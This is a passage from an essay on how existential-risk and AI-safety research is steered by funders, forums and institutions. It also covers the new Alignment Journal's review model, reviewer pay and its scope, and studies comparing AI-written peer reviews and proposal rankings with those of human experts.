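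Even with more money, FHI couldn't freely choose its questions, because Oxford's rules made it nearly impossible to hire senior people whose home discipline wasn't philosophy. FHI began publishing at AI conferences partly because AI researchers doubted that safety was a real science. Sandberg thinks publishing there helped make the subject credible, and in this case the pressure to look academic probably did some good.

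The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) started with a more academic plan and worried more openly about where it would lead. In its report on 2020–21, GPI warned that its research could become too "ivory-tower", serving the concerns of mainstream academics at the expense of people who had to decide where to give money. It planned to have those people help steer the work through regular contact with its researchers.

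GPI also set aside a significant part of its research time for finding questions. For example, a year-long trial project on political institutions looked at whether donors should avoid causes that already have plenty of support. Avoiding them is a common rule in effective altruism, but it may fail when political change happens only after a cause gains many supporters. Two of the researchers began a paper on this question. GPI admitted that its subject needed many more disciplines than philosophy and economics, the only two it had worked on much. It also wanted to do more long-range forecasting because academics had neglected it.

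These protections are sensible, but the remedy for losing touch with practical concerns was to listen more to effective altruists, who already supplied much of GPI's money and many of its recruits. That would keep the research useful to them, but it wouldn't help GPI notice a question that they had all overlooked.

### Steering by funders and forums

Sandberg writes that large, unrestricted grants from a foundation "aligned with FHI's mission" left the institute free to do what it thought mattered most. That was true for people who agreed with the mission. FHI had also taken £0.9 million from the insurer Amlin to study how shared risk models might endanger the whole insurance industry, which Sandberg calls useful work but not a natural fit. A funder's influence is easy to spot in a case like that, but much harder when the funder and the researcher already want the same thing.

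Carla Zoe Cremer, then at FHI, and Luke Kemp of CSER criticised their own field in "Democratising Risk", a preprint of December 2021. They argued that a "techno-utopian" approach dominated the study of existential risk. On this view, humanity's potential lies in advanced technology and enormous future populations, so failing to achieve them counts as a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to separate the study of extinction from this contested ideal and to include a much wider range of people and methods. A researcher who doesn't share the ideal might, for instance, spend less time on the value of settling space and more on how unequal power makes disasters likely.

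Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp wrote on the EA Forum that they had lost friends and collaborators over their paper "Democratising Risk", and that colleagues had disagreed over whether to publish it and whether funders might drop them. Outsiders can't tell how much of the resistance was to the paper's target and how much to its quality. Funders can affect the choice of questions without threatening anyone, because a young researcher who expects to lose a grant will change topic, just as a young academic who expects to lose a referee's support does.

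Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described how the same preferences spread in "Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety", published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They examined forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions, and argued that these reinforce one another. A student might meet the problem on a forum, take advice from the same movement about a career in it, and then apply to its funders with a proposal that cites its forecasts. In 2022 one such funder, the FTX Future Fund, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates of AI risk. The money was for disagreement, but on a question the fund had chosen and in terms of probabilities it had set. (The fund collapsed with its parent company before it could pay.)

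Every academic field has shared assumptions and a few influential funders, so their presence in existential-risk research doesn't show that its conclusions are wrong. Institutes in the field have also paid critics, including Thorstad at GPI and Cremer at FHI. But Thorstad was objecting to his colleagues' answers to their own questions. Forum votes probably also direct criticism toward familiar questions. Readers will upvote a good attack on an argument they know, while a careful paper on a subject they don't follow, like Cohen's theorem, may get a single comment.

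A researcher who needs both a journal publication and a grant has to satisfy referees and funders, whose tastes differ. Together they rule out more questions than either group would alone. The field is probably still better off with some researchers who answer to referees and others who answer to funders, since the two groups are unlikely to neglect all the same questions.

### MIRI's private research

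MIRI already avoided journals, and in November 2018 Nate Soares, who ran it, announced that it would also keep most new results internal unless somebody made a specific case for releasing them. He worried that some ideas could help others build dangerous AI sooner. He also wanted researchers to think without checking whether each idea was safe to share, and to save the effort of explaining their ideas to outsiders.

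MIRI kept much of the research programme it began in 2017 private. Some theoretical work remained public, but outsiders could not judge the rest. In 2020 MIRI reported that the programme had largely failed. It has said little about what it tried, so other researchers may be repeating its mistakes. Secrecy may have been right if the ideas were dangerous, but outsiders can't check that either.

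## New journals, paid reviewers and AI reviewers

Adam Shimi's *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* (2021) used MIRI's "Logical Induction" and the 2019 preprint on learned optimization as examples of work that did not suit a machine-learning conference. He expected conference reviewers to comment usefully on the machine learning but not on what it meant for alignment, while a preprint or forum post might get no careful reading at all. The Alignment Journal opened more than five years later. Its editors pay reviewers and publish a summary of their views. In the meantime, AI models have become good enough at reviewing papers that it is unclear how much reviewing still requires people.

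### Shimi's proposal and its critics

Shimi imagined a board with one editor from each large alignment group and perhaps some independent researchers. At least one reviewer of each paper would work in a different part of alignment from the author. Authors would have to explain how their research helped to align AI and, in a separate document, describe any danger in publishing it. Reviewers would sign their reports, which would appear with the paper. Shimi thought anonymity was hopeless in such a small field, because by the end of his doctorate he could usually tell which of the few qualified people had reviewed his work.

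He also answered readers who feared a "publish or perish" culture. He argued that employers and funders create that pressure, so a journal would be harmless as long as nobody tied jobs or grants to it. That condition is hard to keep, because funders want a trustworthy journal partly to help them choose whom to fund. The organisers of the Alignment Journal name funders among the outsiders they hope to inform.

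Most of the critics who commented thought it was too early to start a journal. A journal can certify work only if readers respect it, and a new one has no reputation. One commenter had heard safety researchers dismiss papers because they came from an existing journal on artificial general intelligence, and had heard others recommend that journal for work no real conference would take. Another feared that a separate journal would isolate safety research from mainstream AI. People worried about existential risk also often choose a subject because academics neglect it, and tend to move on once it becomes respectable, so a successful journal might drive some of them away.

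The most specific critic listed two conditions for starting a journal: about six sympathetic tenured professors, half of them at top-ten universities, should want to be editors, and more than 20 excellent papers a year should be failing to get into the leading AI venues, compared with about two at the time. The critic expected the balance to change within one and a half to three years. The new journal's eight senior editors include professors at MIT, Stanford and University College London, which nearly meets the first condition. The second is much harder to check, because authors who expect rejection may write something else.

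### From preprint to published summary

MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that anyone could submit to the journal. Until then, authors had needed an invitation.

Each paper must already be on arXiv or one of four other preprint servers, under its authors' real names, so the journal only has to check and certify it. But reviewers can easily find out who wrote it, and the experiment with a Nobel laureate's finance paper suggests that this affects their judgement. The Alignment Journal makes exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate server doesn't allow, which should help people writing the position papers and surveys that arXiv now restricts.

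A senior editor may handle the manuscript personally but usually recruits an "action editor" to run the review. Either editor can reject the manuscript at this stage. According to the Alignment Journal's post on adapting to AI, the organisers are also developing an AI tool to look for mistakes that an editor can quickly verify.

The journal's website lists the papers that survive this stage, and any researcher can volunteer to review one. The editors decide whether volunteers are qualified. They also use language models to suggest reviewers, and normally invite at most one person the author recommended. This process could bring together referees from each field a paper draws on, if enough people volunteer or accept an invitation. In October the Alignment Journal listed four papers that needed nine reviewers in total but had three. The journal had just opened, so the shortage may not last.

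Public listing also lets readers notice when a paper never appears, which means the journal rejected it or the authors withdrew it. This may deter some authors from submitting. The organisers said most of the feedback on this decision had been positive.

Under the plans the organisers published in April 2026, reviewers are anonymous during the review and talk with the authors in a confidential, forum-like discussion. A reviewer can ask about a confusing passage before writing a report, and the editor ends the discussion when it stops being useful. Reviewers may use AI as much as they like. The journal may also buy a report from a specialised AI service for about $30, but reviewers would see it only after submitting their own, because otherwise they might all start from the same list of faults and miss the same things.

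When the editors accept a paper, they publish the reviewers' names by default. One reviewer also writes a summary of one to three paragraphs, which appears beside the authors' abstract. It covers the paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely readers. The authors don't have to agree with it, but if they can't get a passage changed, they can withdraw the paper.

The organisers tried these summaries on papers from a 2025 conference. Daniel Herrmann wrote one for a paper by Demski on when an agent would want to keep its own way of making decisions. Herrmann explained why the definitions could be useful, but warned that the theorems needed strong assumptions and that readers hoping for new mathematics "may find the proofs anticlimactic". A philosopher or civil servant would learn much more from this summary than from knowing only that a venue had accepted the paper.

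Rejected papers get no public summary. A reviewer who unfairly sinks a good paper also remains anonymous, as the organisers admit.

### What the journal leaves out

The Alignment Journal has three main criteria:

- **Correctness.** The claims must be "worthy of belief", and authors must put serious caveats where readers will see them, in the abstract if necessary.
- **Insight.** The paper must improve the principled understanding of intelligent systems, so a higher benchmark score is not enough.
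- **Value.** For at least some alignment researchers, it should be the most valuable thing they could read now.

The editors welcome papers that aren't strictly new, including syntheses, refutations of published results and attempts at formalisation that failed for a reason the author can explain. Many journals discourage such work.

The main claim should still matter if the particular model, dataset or benchmark behind it disappeared. The editors therefore decline several common kinds of paper without review:

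- reports of what researchers found inside a neural network, with no formal claim about what such findings can establish
- measurements of what AI systems can do or tend to do, with no theoretical or conceptual advance
- papers that introduce benchmarks or datasets
- training methods that lack a principled basis and rely mainly on good performance
- attacks on AI systems, or defences against them, that ignore theory
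- research agendas and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution
- surveys without deep synthesis

For now, they are also unlikely to review work on human–AI interaction, cognitive science, security engineering, or the ethics, governance and social effects of AI. The table applies these rules to some of the works described earlier, as if they were new submissions. The verdicts are estimates because the editors have discretion.

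| Work | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Logical Induction" | Review | Its theorems don't depend on any particular AI system |
| Thornley's shutdown theorems | Review | They apply decision theory to AI agents |
| "Risks from Learned Optimization" | Probably review | It is a conceptual argument, if the editors find it precise enough |
| Betley and colleagues on emergent misalignment | Uncertain | The editors want rigorous studies of misalignment in leading models, but this one offers little theory |
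| METR's time-horizon study | Desk rejection | It measures capabilities |
| The Remote Labor Index | Desk rejection | It is a benchmark |
| Jones on growth and extinction risk | Probably no review | It concerns the social effects of AI |
| Thorstad on the value of reducing extinction risk | Probably no review | It is moral philosophy, but not about AI systems |

Research on nuclear war or engineered pandemics is outside the journal's subject altogether. Governance researchers also still lack a dedicated venue.

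The editors have good reasons for this choice, since slow review does less harm to theorems than to measurements, and eight senior editors can't competently judge every subject. But the journal will certify little of the evidence that governments most need, such as findings on how capable current models are and which rules would make them safer.

### What reviewers earn

In April 2026 the organisers proposed paying each reviewer $100 plus $20 a page, excluding appendices, and doubling that amount for an excellent review. Reviewers would also get $100 for each week they finished early, measured against a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the published summary. For a 20-page paper, the payments would be as follows.

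| Payment | Standard review, sent within three weeks | Excellent review, sent within two weeks, with the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Base | $500 | $500 |
| Excellence | – | $500 |
| Speed | $100 | $200 |
| Summary | – | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

The April figures may no longer apply. The Alignment Journal's website now promises payment and a bonus for early reviews but gives no amounts.

The proposed schedule pays much more for care than for speed on a long paper. But on a five-page paper, an excellent review and finishing two weeks early each earn an extra $200, so a reviewer has less reason to take the extra time. The organisers expected to change the rates as they learned how people responded.

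They considered an average of about $3,000 a paper reasonable, because they estimated that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. Other journals that pay reviewers offer less. Since April 2026 the *Journal of Finance* has paid $250 for a report that its editor considers prompt and good, according to the journal's *JF Referee Honorarium & Credit Policy Updates*. Times Higher Education's *Can journals that pay peer reviewers succeed?* describes a journal that pays $100 a review out of the £1,950 it charges authors.

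The Alignment Journal plans to charge authors nothing, so it depends on donors. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the journal's first year. In their first announcement, the organisers acknowledged that funders "will naturally influence how the journal develops". A theorist whose research doesn't appeal to those funders may still get a fair review, but only as long as someone pays the reviewers.

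The organisers had already tried paying reviewers for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, the 2025 conference in a series on the mathematics of alignment. They offered $200 for a useful review, another $200 if it was excellent, and $100 for a summary. Each paper had about two and a half reviews, averaging $300 each, so the total with the summary was about $850 a paper.

The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to reply to authors after the conference. They may have lost interest once they had earned most of the money, or the conference deadline may have hurried them at first. The trial had no unpaid group for comparison. When the organisers described it in April 2026, they had not yet sent the payments or asked participants about them. The summaries caused very little conflict between reviewers and authors, which is a more useful result because the organisers had expected trouble.

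They acknowledged several risks of paying reviewers. Editors might reward their friends, or favour short papers because reviews of long ones cost more. Reviewers might argue over whether their work was excellent, or suspect that favourable reviews paid better. Outside academics might see the arrangement as a way for researchers to pocket charitable money. Some of the best reviewers can't accept payment, including most staff of the UK AI Security Institute and American national laboratories, so the journal would offer to donate their fees to a nonprofit of their choice.

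The suspicion about favourable reviews is especially awkward because the organisers considered letting authors help judge review quality. An author who has just received a harsh but correct report is a poor judge of whether it deserves a bonus.

### Paid evaluation without a journal

The Unjournal commissions and publishes evaluations of existing research. It doesn't publish the papers themselves, so it has no reason to stop authors from publishing them elsewhere, whereas the Alignment Journal forbids authors to publish the same paper in another journal or conference. The Unjournal's *Research candidates for evaluation* gives its main fields as economics, quantitative social science, forecasting and policy research, including AI governance and catastrophic risks, so it covers much of what the Alignment Journal turns away.

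The Unjournal pays evaluators $200 to $400, including $100 for being prompt. With prizes, it has committed to an average of $450 per evaluation, according to *For prospective evaluators*. The rate depends on previous public reviewing rather than academic seniority, so a good evaluator without a university post can earn the higher rate on the same terms as a professor.

The Unjournal's known output is small compared with a large conference's. For a study of AI ratings, it compared between 33 and 45 of its human evaluations with ones by AI models, so it must have completed at least a few dozen.

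In 2026 The Unjournal's team began choosing recent AI research to evaluate. Its *AI economics & governance* page lists candidate papers with a short brief on each, and staff and visitors rate how urgently each paper needs an evaluation. Most candidates must have appeared or changed substantially since April 2026. The team also considers which current policy debates a paper could inform, a question that disciplinary journals would seldom put first. A listed paper is only a candidate, so experts may not have checked it.

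### Comparing AI reviews with paid experts' reviews

The Unjournal's study found that the strongest AI models' overall ratings agreed with human ratings about as well as human ratings agreed with one another, though the sample was too small to be sure. Human reviewers often disagree, so matching their level of agreement is a fairly low standard.

The AAAI-26 conference tested the idea on a much larger scale by giving every paper one AI review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that the system produced all the reviews in less than 24 hours, for under $1 each. The reviews gave no score or recommendation. In 5,834 survey responses, authors, reviewers and conference officials rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures of quality, especially finding technical errors. About 47% of reviewers thought the AI had raised concerns that people would struggle to notice, and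 49% thought it had missed things people would catch. Only 14% said it had changed their evaluation. The AI sometimes misread equations and tables, and had trouble telling important problems from trivial ones.

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with expert reviews from Harvard's rapidPeer service. They chose a stronger comparison than overworked conference reviewers, who might be easy to beat. rapidPeer pays outside experts to read academics' drafts in full and suggest improvements before the drafts are submitted to a journal. The study used 124 of these drafts and 134 expert reviews from 2019 to 2026. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high.

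King and Worthington had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 review the same papers in two ways. In one, it had the experts' instructions and no extra tools. In the other, it had instructions written for an AI and could search the web. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared each AI review with a human one, overall and on up to seven topics, such as methods, weaknesses and sources. It compared each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times.

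When Claude could search the web, its review won in 132 of the 134 pairs, and the other two had no consistent winner. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that the result was nearly the same when GPT-5.5 could also read the manuscript. The advantage remained after King and Worthington had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style, which suggests that the AI judge was not simply favoring AI prose.

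Three former journal editors each judged ten pairs of reviews without knowing that one review in each pair came from an AI. They chose the AI's review in 26 of 30 judgements. In a separate check, 5.5% of assessed claims in the AI reviews were marked incorrect, compared with 15.9% in the human reviews, according to counts in EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). The AI worked without web search for that check.

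The editors had not read the manuscripts, so they could judge how helpful a review looked but not whether it had missed the paper's worst mistake. The claim check doesn't detect such omissions either, because a review can leave out the most important point even if everything it says is true. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, adds that the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects, and that the sample contained very little qualitative work. The second objection matters for existential-risk research, which includes a lot of conceptual argument. King and Worthington say they included some purely qualitative studies but accept that the result may not extend beyond rapidPeer and the social sciences.

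They didn't test whether the AI's advice helped authors write better papers or would help an editor choose what to publish. They disclosed a conflict of interest because they helped create and run rapidPeer, though finding that AI outperforms its paid reviewers does little to promote the service.

The evidence is strong enough for authors to use AI reviews as advice before submitting. An independent researcher with no colleagues nearby can now get detailed criticism for very little money, and can reject any point that turns out to be wrong. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, would go further in using AI to improve papers, but thinks an accountable person should still decide which papers a field ought to read.

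### Choosing between research proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton tested something closer to that decision in *TASTE*, published in August 2026. They gave AI models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and compared the models' choices with experts' choices. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so even the best model may have done little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

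Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models. Two scored near chance (50%), and GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly below it, which could easily be bad luck on so few pairs. Still, the rerun gives no sign that newer models are getting better at this task.

These results are compatible with King and Worthington's. An AI reviewer can compare a paper's conclusions with its data, look for missing sources and suggest clearer wording. Each valid point makes the review more useful, even if the reviewer doesn't know which matters most. But someone choosing between two proposals has no results to check and must weigh everything to reach a single verdict. A model could correctly list ten weaknesses in each proposal and still choose the less promising one. Similarly, the AAAI-26 system found real problems but couldn't rank them by importance.

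The two studies also defined success differently. GPT-5.5 and the former editors judged which review was better, while *TASTE* scored agreement with experts about which research was better. Humans' estimated score of 77% implies that competent people often disagree about which research is better, so some of the models' "errors" may have been reasonable choices. A better test would be to follow the proposals for several years and see which ones led to useful work.

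An editor at the Alignment Journal has to judge whether a paper is correct and whether it is worth reading now. Current AI models can help a lot with checking correctness, as long as somebody verifies the faults they report. *TASTE* gives the editor little reason to take a model's advice over a good reviewer's on whether the paper is worth reading now.
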